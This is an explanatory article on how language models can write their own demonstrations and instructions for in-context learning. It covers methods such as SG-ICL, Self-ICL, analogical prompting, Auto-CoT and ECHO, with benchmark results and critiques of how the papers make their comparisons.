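# Demonstrations and instructions that language models write for themselves, compared with examples from a dataset

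## How examples and instructions in a prompt work, and where they come from

A large language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picking one, appending it, and repeating. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Adding a few solved examples or a short explanation of how to do the task to the prompt often raises the share of correct answers. People used to write this material by hand or take it from datasets, but a language model can also write it and then use it to answer the question.

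In-context learning means performing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the idea famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added and 71.2% with several. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the weights stay the same after each call, so the next prompt has to contain the examples again.

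### One question, three prompts

Here is one small arithmetic problem in three prompts.

| Prompt | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A kitchen has 23 apples. It uses 20 and buys 6. How many apples does it have now? |
| With a demonstration | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many balls does he have? Answer: 11. *Then the apple question.* |
| With an instruction | Start from the first amount, subtract whatever goes out and add whatever comes in. *Then the apple question.* |

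The apple problem is the test question, which the model has to answer. A demonstration is a question with its answer, placed before the test question. An instruction is a general description of how to solve the task. Any demonstrations and instructions that come before the test question make up the context.

Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations and few-shot prompting uses a few, but papers apply these terms differently. Brown and colleagues included an instruction in their zero-shot prompts, while other papers use only the question, so two "zero-shot" scores may come from rather different prompts. The number of demonstrations in few-shot prompts also varies. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, while the reasoning experiments that followed mostly used eight or fewer.

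Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) survey several theories of why demonstrations help in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* and conclude that the reasons remain largely unclear. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. The difference matters for self-generated context, meaning demonstrations or instructions written by the same model that then answers. A model can hardly give itself a skill its weights lack, but the context it writes might well trigger a procedure that the question alone does not.

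Sensitivity to the choice of examples is much better documented. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew five random sets of examples for SST-2, a sentiment task, and GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on the same task between 54.3% and 93.4%. A single draw of dataset examples is therefore an unreliable baseline for judging self-written ones.

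### Chain of thought

Wei and colleagues added reasoning to the demonstrations, which ordinarily give only the answer. Before the answer, 11, their demonstration explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then tends to write out steps for the test question as well. A chain of thought is such a series of reasoning steps before the final answer, and the written reasoning inside a demonstration is its rationale. In their version of the apple problem, the model answers 27 when the demonstration gives only the answer, but with a rationale it writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

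Eight hand-written demonstrations of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Wei and colleagues also tested three alternatives. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K but helped on problems of one or two steps. A row of dots, which gives the model extra tokens to compute with but no content, did about as well as demonstrations that gave only the answer, and so did a rationale placed after the answer. The steps therefore need content, and they need to come before the answer so that it can depend on them.

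In these experiments, the effect appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. A year earlier, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that having models write a solution before the answer lowered their accuracy on competition math problems.

Demonstrations turned out not to be necessary for eliciting the steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used one fixed phrase for every task, "Let's think step by step", and called the model twice:

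1. The first prompt holds the question and the phrase. The model continues with its reasoning.
2. The second prompt repeats all of that, reasoning included, and ends with a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes it, and a small script picks out the first number.

The next table gives their accuracies for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of 2022. MultiArith is another set of word problems, easier than GSM8K.

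| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot with the phrase | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with rationales | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain comes from simply getting the model to write out its reasoning. Human-written demonstrations with rationales add another 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K, which is roughly the additional gain that self-written demonstrations could provide.

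The phrase did not help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On Coin Flip, a yes-or-no task, the size of the gain depended on the wording of the cue for the answer. With one cue, the phrase raised accuracy from 12.8%, which is far below guessing, to 91.4%, a gain of about 79 points. With a plainer cue, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 87.8%, a gain of 34 points.

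These scores are all from 2022. By October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues described chain of thought as a standard way of prompting.

### The notation

Yang, Ma and Wei (2023), in *Auto-ICL*, write the context as a set

C = {i, (q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}

where i is an instruction and each pair (qⱼ, aⱼ) is a demonstration, with any rationale counted as part of aⱼ. Either part may be missing. With q for the test question and M for the model, the answer is

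â ~ P_M( · | C, q)

which reads: the answer â comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations, given the context and the test question. In practice there is usually no chance involved. Both Kojima and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had the model take the most probable token at every step.

Self-generated context adds one step before this:

Ĉ ~ P_M( · | p, r), and then â ~ P_M( · | Ĉ, q)

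Here p is a request, for instance to write and solve some similar problems, and r is the material the model works from, which may be the test question alone (r = q) or a handful of questions from a dataset (r = {q₁, …, qₙ}). The hat on Ĉ means that the model wrote it.

Liu and colleagues write the same probability as the product over t of p(yₜ | C, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Every token therefore depends on the entire context. The second formula for â differs from the first only in replacing C with Ĉ, so a false statement in Ĉ conditions the answer in the same way as a true one from a textbook.

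### Where the context comes from

The sources of context differ mainly in what somebody must have at hand before the test question arrives.

| Source of the context | Who writes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | A person writes or picks the questions and writes out the solutions | A person who can solve the task; in effect, a few labels |
| Labelled examples retrieved by similarity | The dataset supplies questions and correct answers | A labelled dataset and a way to measure similarity |
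| Dataset questions with model-written answers | The dataset supplies questions, the model answers them | Unlabelled questions of the same kind |
| Questions and answers both written by the model | The model | Only the test question |
| Instruction written by a person | A person | A person who understands the task; no dataset |
| Instruction written by the model | The model | Only the test question, or unlabelled questions, or labelled pairs, depending on the method |

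A labelled example is a dataset question paired with its correct answer. The labels often cost more to get than the questions. Someone who runs a help desk, for example, has thousands of questions but may have no checked answers. Methods such as Auto-CoT, which combines dataset questions with model-written rationales, are meant for this situation. Someone who types a single unusual question into a chatbot has only that question to work from.

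The methods in the table also differ in how often they need new demonstrations or instructions. The same eight human-written demonstrations serve a whole task, and so does an instruction that the model writes once from a few dataset questions. Similarity retrieval picks new examples for each test question, and a model that bases its examples on the test question has to write new ones each time.

Retrieval by similarity relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, smaller model computes for a sentence, so that sentences with related meanings get nearby lists. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. KATE, a method from Liu and colleagues, embeds the test question and every question in a training set, then puts the k nearest training questions and their correct answers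 into the prompt.

On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a factual question set, GPT-3 scored 46.0 with the ten nearest examples and 31.0 with the ten farthest. The sample is small and the contrast is extreme, since nobody would deliberately choose the farthest examples. A fairer comparison comes from classifying film reviews, where GPT-3 averaged 87.95% with three random examples and scored 91.99% with three retrieved ones. Copying the majority label of the retrieved examples, without GPT-3, scored 50.20%, about the same as guessing, so the retrieved examples evidently helped the model in some way other than giving away the answer through their labels.

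Selecting examples by similarity has a drawback for reasoning tasks. Luo and colleagues note that most retrievers compare wording or topic, and few compare the structure of a problem. For a question about apples, a retriever may pick another question about apples that needs a different calculation.

The word "retrieving" has different meanings in this literature. Luo and colleagues mostly use it for choosing labelled examples that are similar to the test question. Yang and colleagues use it for taking questions at random from the dataset, without their answers. Their methods therefore belong in the third row of the table or, when the model condenses its answers into an instruction, in the last. However, their results table also lists ordinary few-shot prompting, which does use labels, under "retrieving". A finding that retrieved context beats generated context is therefore evidence about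 the value of correct answers only if the retrieved examples were labelled.

### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the experiments draw on the same ten benchmarks.

- GSM8K has 8,500 school word problems of two to eight steps, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with worked solutions.
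- AQUA (also AQuA or AQUA-RAT) has about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with rationales, from Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*.
- MultiArith has 600 short word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic, and goes back to Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*.
- SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations; Yang and colleagues file it under "Theory of Mind".
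- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.
- CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, such as where to go to be among people.
- Coin Flip starts with a coin heads up, lists who flips it and who does not, and asks whether it is still heads up.
- Last Letters asks for the last letters of the words in a name, joined together, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya".
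- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 tasks from the larger BIG-bench suite on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater.

The datasets differ in quality. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors that break them, and they criticize AQUA for problems built from templates and for poorly checked rationales. Random guessing is right about 50% of the time on Coin Flip, 20% on the five-option sets, and almost never where the answer is a free-form number or string.

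Yang and colleagues also scored each method on only 200 random questions per dataset. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a lead of two or three points on one of these benchmarks may be due entirely to which questions were sampled.

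## Writing demonstrations from the test question alone

Without a dataset, the model has to write demonstrations from the test question alone. Five methods from 2022 and 2023 work this way. They differ mainly in where the examples' answers come from and in whether the model writes the examples and solves the test question in the same call.

### SG-ICL: the label comes first

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) designed Self-Generated In-Context Learning (SG-ICL) for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The method needs the test question (here, the review) and the list of possible labels.

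1. The prompt gives the test review and asks for another review with a particular label, for instance "negative". The model writes one.
2. The new review and the requested label make one demonstration. Step 1 repeats until there are eight.
3. The eight demonstrations go in front of the test review. The answer is whichever label the model then rates as the most probable continuation.

SG-ICL uses eight short generations and one final call per test question. The model doesn't have to solve its own examples, because it writes each one to fit a given label, but nothing checks that a review written as "negative" is actually negative. For tasks about pairs of sentences, SG-ICL keeps the first sentence of the test question and has the model write only the second.

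Kim and colleagues tested SG-ICL on four tasks with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In SST-2 and SST-5, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews, using two and five labels respectively. In RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and CB is the same task with a third option, "neither". SG-ICL beat zero-shot prompting on all four tasks, and its accuracy varied much less from run to run than when the prompt used randomly chosen labelled examples.

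On the two sentiment tasks, Kim and colleagues also compared the eight written examples with one to eight labelled ones. The written examples beat up to five labelled ones, so Kim and colleagues valued one written example at about 0.6 (5/8) of a labelled one. This is a rough estimate for one small model on sentiment, and it probably doesn't carry over to problems with long solutions.

In another experiment, they left the test review out of the request and gave only the label. The reviews the model wrote were then barely similar to the test review (a cosine similarity of about 0.07, against 0.31 with the review included). Accuracy was still higher than zero-shot, but by a smaller margin. So part of the benefit comes from just showing the format and the labels.

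### Self-ICL: new questions, then zero-shot answers

SG-ICL needs a fixed list of labels, and many tasks have none. In a task about recommending films, for example, each multiple-choice question has its own four titles as options. *Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement and takes the test question and a short description of the task.

1. One call asks for three "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions of the same kind.
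2. Three calls answer these questions one at a time, zero-shot. The model either answers directly or first reasons after "Let's think step by step".
3. One call puts the three questions and their answers before the test question and asks for the final answer.

Chen and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, on the 23 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They count puzzles with three, five and seven objects as separate tasks, which brings the benchmark's total to 27. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 multiple-choice tasks.

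| Context | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 50.81% | 53.22% |
| Three self-written examples | 53.93% | 55.54% |
| Three real examples with correct answers | 55.49% | not tested |

With direct answers, Self-ICL scored higher on 18 tasks and lower on 5. With chain of thought, it scored higher on 16, tied on 2 and scored lower on 5. Chen and colleagues describe its 55.54% with chain of thought as on par with real examples. However, their cost breakdown lists the run with real examples under direct prompting, so that run seems not to have used chain of thought. If so, the like-for-like comparison is between 53.93% for Self-ICL with direct answers and 55.49% for real examples, and the self-written examples gave roughly two thirds of the gain from real ones.

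The effect varied widely between tasks. On Navigate, which asks whether a list of moves leads back to the start, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 68.0%. On Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have done something, it fell from 57.6% to 35.6%. Real examples also did badly on Temporal Sequences, at 39.2%, so examples from any source may lower this model's accuracy on that task.

Two other models gained less. PaLM 2's text-bison-001 went from 37.78% to 38.83% and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 48.52% to 49.72%. Both gains are statistically significant over 5,511 questions, but text-bison improved on only 11 of the 23 tasks and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 13. Text-davinci-003, which improved on 18 tasks, seems to be at the favourable end of the range.

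### SEC and analogical prompting: the solution comes with the question

*Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023) introduces self-contemplation prompting (SEC), in which the model writes each example complete with its solution. SEC normally takes two calls to the model. The first prompt contains the test question, a request for examples and a description of the output format. For GSM8K, the request is for "five similar questions with step by step reasoning process and an integer answer". A script splits the output into separate examples, which go before the test question in the second prompt. In a simpler version, the model writes questions and answers without the reasoning.

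The script can only use examples in the right format. If the output doesn't fit, SEC changes the prompt slightly, raises the temperature (a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen) and tries again, so some questions take more than two calls. GSM8K has only whole-number answers, but the model's own problems don't always work out to whole numbers, so Li and colleagues rounded those answers, accepting that this could make them inexact. Overall, they found SEC about as accurate as using human-written demonstrations.

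Analogical prompting needs only one model call. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) based *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* on the psychological concept of analogical reasoning, which means solving a new problem by recalling similar ones. Their prompt gives the test question and asks the model to recall a few relevant problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the original, all in one output. For programming tasks, the prompt can also ask for a short tutorial.

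In one example, six crew members on a plane receive three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the question is how likely it is that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote three problems about drawing balls or marbles from a container. In one, a bag holds 5 red and 3 blue balls, and the chance of drawing two red ones is 5/8 × 4/7 = 5/14. It then solved the test question the same way and got 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5. Retrieval by similarity tends to miss problems like these, which use the same calculation as the test question but are about a different topic.

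### A worked example

The appendix of *Auto-ICL* gives a full example of such a process, with the work divided differently again. Yang and colleagues use this test question: two friends have 9 red sticks, 5 more blue sticks than red, and 3 fewer yellow sticks than blue. How many sticks do they have?

First, a prompt asks the model for five questions "with the same structure" and their answers. The model returned only the questions, which were about marbles, Legos, toy cars, basketballs and playing cards. In the marble problem, two siblings have 12 green marbles, 3 more blue than green, and 2 fewer red than blue.

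Next, the model solves each of these with "Let's think step by step". For the marbles it wrote:

- Blue: 12 + 3 = 15
- Red: 15 − 2 = 13
- Total: 12 + 15 + 13 = 40

Finally, the five solved problems go before the test question, and the model writes:

- Blue: 9 + 5 = 14
- Yellow: 14 − 3 = 11
- Total: 9 + 14 + 11 = 34

All six problems have the same form. If the first amount is a, the second is b more than the first, and the third is c fewer than the second, the total is a + (a + b) + (a + b − c), or 3a + 2b − c. The total is 36 + 6 − 2 = 40 for the marbles and 27 + 10 − 3 = 34 for the sticks. The final solution follows the marble solution almost word for word, with new numbers and colours. The model could write the marble problem without knowing how to solve the stick problem, because it only had to keep the wording and swap the details. But it then had to solve the marble problem without help,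 which is just as hard as solving the stick problem that way. If it had misread "2 less than the blue marbles", it could easily have repeated the mistake with the sticks.

### One call or several

The methods compare as follows in what they need and how often they call the model for each test question.

| Method | Needed besides the test question | Calls | Source of the answers in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
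| SG-ICL | List of labels | 8 short ones + 1 | The request |
| Self-ICL | Task description | 1 + 3 + 1 | A separate zero-shot call for each |
| Auto-ICL, with five examples | Nothing | 1 + 5 + 1 | A separate call for each, with reasoning |
| SEC | Output format for the task | 1 + 1 | Written together with the questions |
| Analogical prompting | Nothing | 1 | Written together with the questions |

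When the model writes its examples and its answer in separate calls, the answer comes from P_M( · | Ĉ, q), where Ĉ is the context the model wrote and q is the test question. The answering call leaves out p, the request that produced the examples. In a single call, the answer comes from P_M( · | p, q, Ĉ), so the model conditions on the test question when it writes the examples and still conditions on the original request when it writes the answer.

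Yasunaga and colleagues also tried generating the examples independently and then putting them into a new prompt. They report comparable performance but give no figures, and they chose the single call because it is more convenient. In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that a single call always beat a fresh prompt containing the self-written example across five models.

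With separate calls, a program can inspect the examples before using them, as SEC does when it rejects badly formatted output. In a single call, a bad example is already in the text when the model starts on the test question.

### How similar the examples should be

Examples close to the test question are more likely to need the same method. But Chen and colleagues point to earlier work on the copying effect, which found that models tend to copy a demonstration's answer when the demonstration closely resembles the test question. Copying does harm if the demonstration's answer is wrong, or if it is right but the test question differs in some small detail.

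That is why the Self-ICL request contains the words "new", "diverse" and "creative". When Chen and colleagues removed them, the questions the model wrote became more similar to the test question and accuracy fell. They also tried showing the model several test questions at once, to give it more information for writing examples. Accuracy was essentially the same as with the three words.

To check whether the written questions were still too close, they computed for each test question q

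d(q) = (1/k) Σ sim(q, x̂ᵢ) − (1/k) Σ sim(q, xᵢ)

where x̂₁ … x̂ₖ are the written questions, x₁ … xₖ are random real ones from the same task, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A positive d means that the written questions are closer to the test question than real ones usually are. Averaged over each task, d stayed within about 5 percentage points of zero for most of the 23 tasks.

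Yasunaga and colleagues found that some models wrote the same problem several times, so their prompt asks for problems that differ from each other and from the test question. With this request, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.8% on GSM8K and from 35.2% to 37.3% on MATH. "Think step by step" with no examples scored 75.8% on GSM8K, so without the request for distinct problems, the self-written examples added only 0.1 percentage points on that benchmark.

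It is less clear whether the examples need to be relevant at all. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) kept the analogical prompt but changed the kind of example the model was told to write. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo three times on 500 questions each from GSM8K and MATH, and on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Examples requested | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
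| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

The model followed the request. On GSM8K, the average similarity to the test question was 0.54 for relevant problems and 0.06 for biology questions. Yet biology questions, such as one about photosynthesis, were more useful as demonstrations for school word problems than relevant word problems were. Qin and colleagues suspected that relevant problems are harder and that the model therefore gets more of them wrong. For MATH, they checked 50 relevant problems and 50 random maths problems written by the model by hand, and found that the solutions were right for 62% of the relevant problems and 86% of the random ones.

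Tailoring examples to the test question has a weakness. If the model can't solve the test question, it will often fail on a close copy too, while an easier problem at least gives it a correct solution to imitate. Relevant examples still had the best average on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so whether relevance or correctness matters more evidently depends on the task.

### How many examples to write

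Yasunaga and colleagues varied the number from one to five, again with GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Examples written | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 37.1% |

They attribute the lower score with one example to the model relying too heavily on that example. Scores are about the same with three or more. GSM8K's full test set has 1,319 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 0.3-point difference between three and five examples could easily be due to chance.

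Self-ICL also did better with three examples than with one, and one was clearly better than none. In Gwak and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, the result depended on the number of calls. In a single call, accuracy was 35.2% with one example, 38.9% with two and 38.2% with four. With the examples moved to a fresh prompt, it was 33.6%, 31.9% and 32.4%, so extra examples didn't help at all. (All these scores are low for a model of late 2024, and only the differences between them are of interest.)

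SEC often performed best with about two examples on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, while human-written demonstrations needed more to reach their best performance. Li and colleagues suggest this is because SEC's examples only have to suit one question, whereas a fixed set has to cover every type of question in the dataset. They also found that on GSM8K each further example was less similar to the test question than the one before, which is another reason to use only a few.

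On HumanEval, accuracy declined slightly as the number of examples grew. Li and colleagues looked at problems where an additional example changed the outcome. Going from one example to two fixed 13 wrong programs and broke 7 correct ones, while going from two to three fixed only 3 and broke 13.

Their explanation is that the examples were too easy, which led the model to underestimate the task. The written programs averaged about 7 lines and the reference solutions 7.8, which is a small difference. The 7 programs that a second example broke are better evidence, since their average length fell from 23.1 lines to 12.5. But the 13 programs that a third example broke hardly changed in length, so excessive simplicity can't be the full explanation.

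The code examples were also less tailored to the test problem than they were meant to be. In 17 of the 32 cases that Li and colleagues examined, the same simple exercise appeared among the first two examples.

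## Writing answers to questions taken from a dataset

If unlabelled questions are available, the model only has to write the answers. Real questions have the right format and a realistic difficulty, but nobody has checked the model's answers. The method also needs a way to choose which questions to use.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, found that using the questions most similar to the test question worked worse than picking questions at random. They designed their method, Auto-CoT, around that result.

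### Why similar questions did worse

The experiment used text-davinci-002 and the 600 questions of MultiArith. For each test question, Zhang and colleagues selected eight other questions from the same set. One version used the eight nearest to the test question by cosine similarity, and the other used eight chosen at random. The model answered each of the eight zero-shot, prompted with "Let's think step by step". Zhang and colleagues then placed the eight questions, with the model's rationales and answers, before the test question.

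They repeated the comparison on GSM8K and AQUA, whose training sets come with correct rationales, and used those instead of the model's own.

| Demonstrations | MultiArith, model's answers | GSM8K, correct answers | AQUA, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the phrase | 78.7% | 40.7% | 33.5% |
| Human-written | 91.7% | 46.9% | 35.8% |
| Random questions | 86.2% | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| Similar questions | 82.8% | 48.0% | 39.7% |

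On MultiArith, the model got 128 questions wrong zero-shot. With similar demonstrations it still got 60 of these wrong (46.9%), and with random ones only 33 (25.8%). The overall accuracies imply that, of the 472 questions it had solved zero-shot, it missed about 43 with similar demonstrations and 50 with random ones. So similar demonstrations did worse than random ones only on questions the model couldn't solve zero-shot, and it probably couldn't solve the questions most similar to those either.

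One test question asks how long a chef will take to cook the rest of 15 potatoes when 8 are already cooked and each takes 9 minutes. A similar question retrieved from the dataset has 13 potatoes, 5 already cooked, and 6 minutes for each. The model had correctly worked out 48 minutes for the remaining 8, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78. With this and a similar mistake in the prompt, it made the same error on the test question and answered 135. With random demonstrations it gave the right answer, 63, even though one of them, about a restaurant bill, contained an unrelated mistake.

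Zhang and colleagues then checked whether such mistakes cluster. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides embeddings into k groups so that each embedding lies close to the centre of its group. With eight groups, the model's zero-shot error rate was 52.3% in the worst group, compared with 21.3% overall. If all the neighbours of a test question in that group also belonged to it, about four of the question's eight demonstrations would be wrong, and the mistakes would tend to be of the same kind.

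The results with correct rationales fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. Similar questions beat random ones by only 0.4 points on GSM8K. On AQUA the lead is 3.5 points, or about nine of the 254 test questions. Supplying correct rationales on MultiArith would have been a cleaner test than switching to other datasets.

### Auto-CoT step by step

Auto-CoT picks questions that are unlike each other, so that at most one comes from any group with frequent errors.

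1. Compute an embedding for every question in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues used a model called Sentence-BERT.
2. Divide the questions into k clusters with k-means, where k is the number of demonstrations wanted (eight for most datasets).
3. In each cluster, start with the question closest to the centre and have the model write a rationale and answer for it zero-shot.
4. Keep the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the rationale at most five steps, which a script counts by line breaks. On arithmetic tasks other than AQUA, the answer must also appear in the rationale. If the result fails, try the next closest question.
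5. Put the k demonstrations before every test question.

Because of the last step, Auto-CoT needs only one set of demonstrations for the whole dataset. This saves compute, but the demonstrations don't adapt to the individual test question. *CDW-CoT* (2025) criticizes this because accuracy with one fixed prompt varied a lot between clusters.

Choosing questions near the centre of each cluster seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations with correct answers, accuracy on MultiArith was 93.7% with central questions, 89.2% with random questions from each cluster, and 88.7% with the questions farthest from the centre.

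Their argument for clustering contains a mistake. They suppose that all the wrong answers fall into one cluster, and conclude that the chance of getting eight correct demonstrations is above 7/8. That assumption only guarantees that at least seven of the eight will be correct. The eighth comes from the bad cluster, where the error rate is 52.3%, so a random draw would be right only about 48% of the time. The limits on length improve these odds, because the model's wrong answers often come with long questions and long rationales. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the filters reduced the average number of wrong demonstrations from 5 to 1.7 out of 8.

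Auto-CoT needs a collection of questions before it can start. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version for questions that arrive over time. It answers the first batch of 30 zero-shot, stores the questions with their rationales, and builds demonstrations from the growing store. From the second batch on, it did about as well on MultiArith as human-written demonstrations.

### Results on ten datasets

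The next table gives the original results for text-davinci-002. The Auto-CoT results are averages over three runs, and the last column shows the average number of Auto-CoT demonstrations with wrong rationales. SingleEq and SVAMP are two more sets of short word problems, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

| Dataset | Zero-shot with the phrase | Human-written | Auto-CoT | Wrong demonstrations |
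|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 78.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3 of 8 |
| GSM8K | 40.7% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 1.7 of 8 |
| AddSub | 74.7% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 1.7 of 8 |
| AQUA | 33.5% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 1 of 4 |
| SingleEq | 78.7% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 1 of 8 |
| SVAMP | 63.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 0.7 of 8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.6% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 2.7 of 7 |
| StrategyQA | 54.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 2.3 of 6 |
| Last Letters | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 0 of 4 |
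| Coin Flip | 91.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 0 of 8 |

Auto-CoT matches or beats human-written demonstrations on all ten datasets and scores 1.1 points higher on average. This is good evidence that it can replace them for this model, but not that it is better. Zhang and colleagues took the scores for human-written demonstrations from an earlier paper. In Kojima and colleagues' runs with the same model, human-written demonstrations scored slightly above Auto-CoT on MultiArith and GSM8K. The comparison also used one set of human-written demonstrations for five of the six arithmetic datasets, while Auto-CoT made a new set for each.

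The same problem comes up with Codex, an OpenAI model for code. Zhang and colleagues give 62.8% for Auto-CoT on GSM8K and 59.4% for human-written demonstrations. But Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, whose own method keeps only rationales that reach a known correct answer, list 63.1% for the human-written ones. (Yang and colleagues later reran Auto-CoT as a baseline for Auto-ICL.)

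### Whether one or two wrong demonstrations matter

Zhang and colleagues claim that one or two wrong demonstrations in eight do not harm overall performance. When they varied the share of wrong demonstrations on MultiArith, Auto-CoT's accuracy did not fall significantly even when half were wrong. Accuracy fell more when the demonstrations came from the test question's own cluster.

That result comes from one model on one fairly easy dataset. The table offers some indirect support, since Auto-CoT did about as well as human-written demonstrations on CommonsenseQA even though more than a third of its own demonstrations were wrong. But the table doesn't show how much better Auto-CoT would have done with those mistakes corrected.

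The GSM8K prompt contains a typical mistake. A shop has 100 customers on the first day, 50 more than that on the second, and 500 in total by the end of the third. The model's rationale gives 500 as the count for the third day alone, but the answer should be 500 − 100 − 150 = 250. The rationale passes every filter because it is short and contains the number 500.

An answer that doesn't follow from its rationale seems especially harmful, which is why Auto-CoT checks that the answer appears in the rationale. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took human-written demonstrations that scored 91.7% and shuffled one part among them. Accuracy fell to 73.8% with shuffled questions, 43.8% with shuffled rationales and 17.0% with shuffled answers. Shuffling breaks all the demonstrations at once, so these results don't contradict the claim about one or two.

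### ECHO: rewriting the rationales

Auto-CoT's demonstrations differ in how they reason as well as in what they are about, since the model writes each rationale separately. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, argue that such a mixture is hard to learn from. They cite cognitive load theory, according to which people learn best when the material puts little strain on working memory. Their method, ECHO, starts with the same clustering and filters as Auto-CoT and then rewrites the rationales:

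1. Choose one demonstration at random and set aside its rationale and answer.
2. Put the other demonstrations, in shuffled order, before its question, and have the model write a new rationale and answer.
3. Replace the old version immediately, so that the next rewrite already uses the new one.
4. Continue until every demonstration has had its turn. This completes one round, and ECHO runs T rounds.

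If D is the set of demonstrations and dᵢ the one with question qᵢ, each rewrite is

r̂ᵢ ~ P_M( · | D without dᵢ, qᵢ)

ECHO can start with more demonstrations than the final prompt needs, up to about 20, and drop the extra ones at the end. Rewriting k demonstrations over T rounds takes T × k additional calls. On GSM8K, four rounds increase the total number of calls by 5.8%.

One of Jin and Lu's examples asks how many wrappers Danny had at first if he found 30 at the park and now has 57. In the zero-shot rationale, the model added the numbers and got 87. After one round, and again after five, it subtracted them and got 27, which is correct. After 32 rounds, it tried to fit everything into a single equation and got 44.

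Jin and Lu give a short argument for why rewriting should help. Demonstrations make the model more accurate than it is zero-shot, so answers written with demonstrations should be better than the original ones, and the next round should be better again. If R_t is the set of rationales after t rounds and p the probability that they are correct, this gives

p(R_T) ≥ … ≥ p(R₁) ≥ p(R₀)

They offer this as a hypothesis, but their results contradict it as a general rule, because accuracy peaked at around four rounds and then declined. The loop has no step that checks answers, so rewriting can spread mistakes as well as remove them.

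The next table shows average accuracies for GPT-3.5-turbo on the same ten datasets.

| Demonstrations | Arithmetic | Commonsense | Symbolic | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 82.1% | 69.7% | 88.5% | 80.9% |
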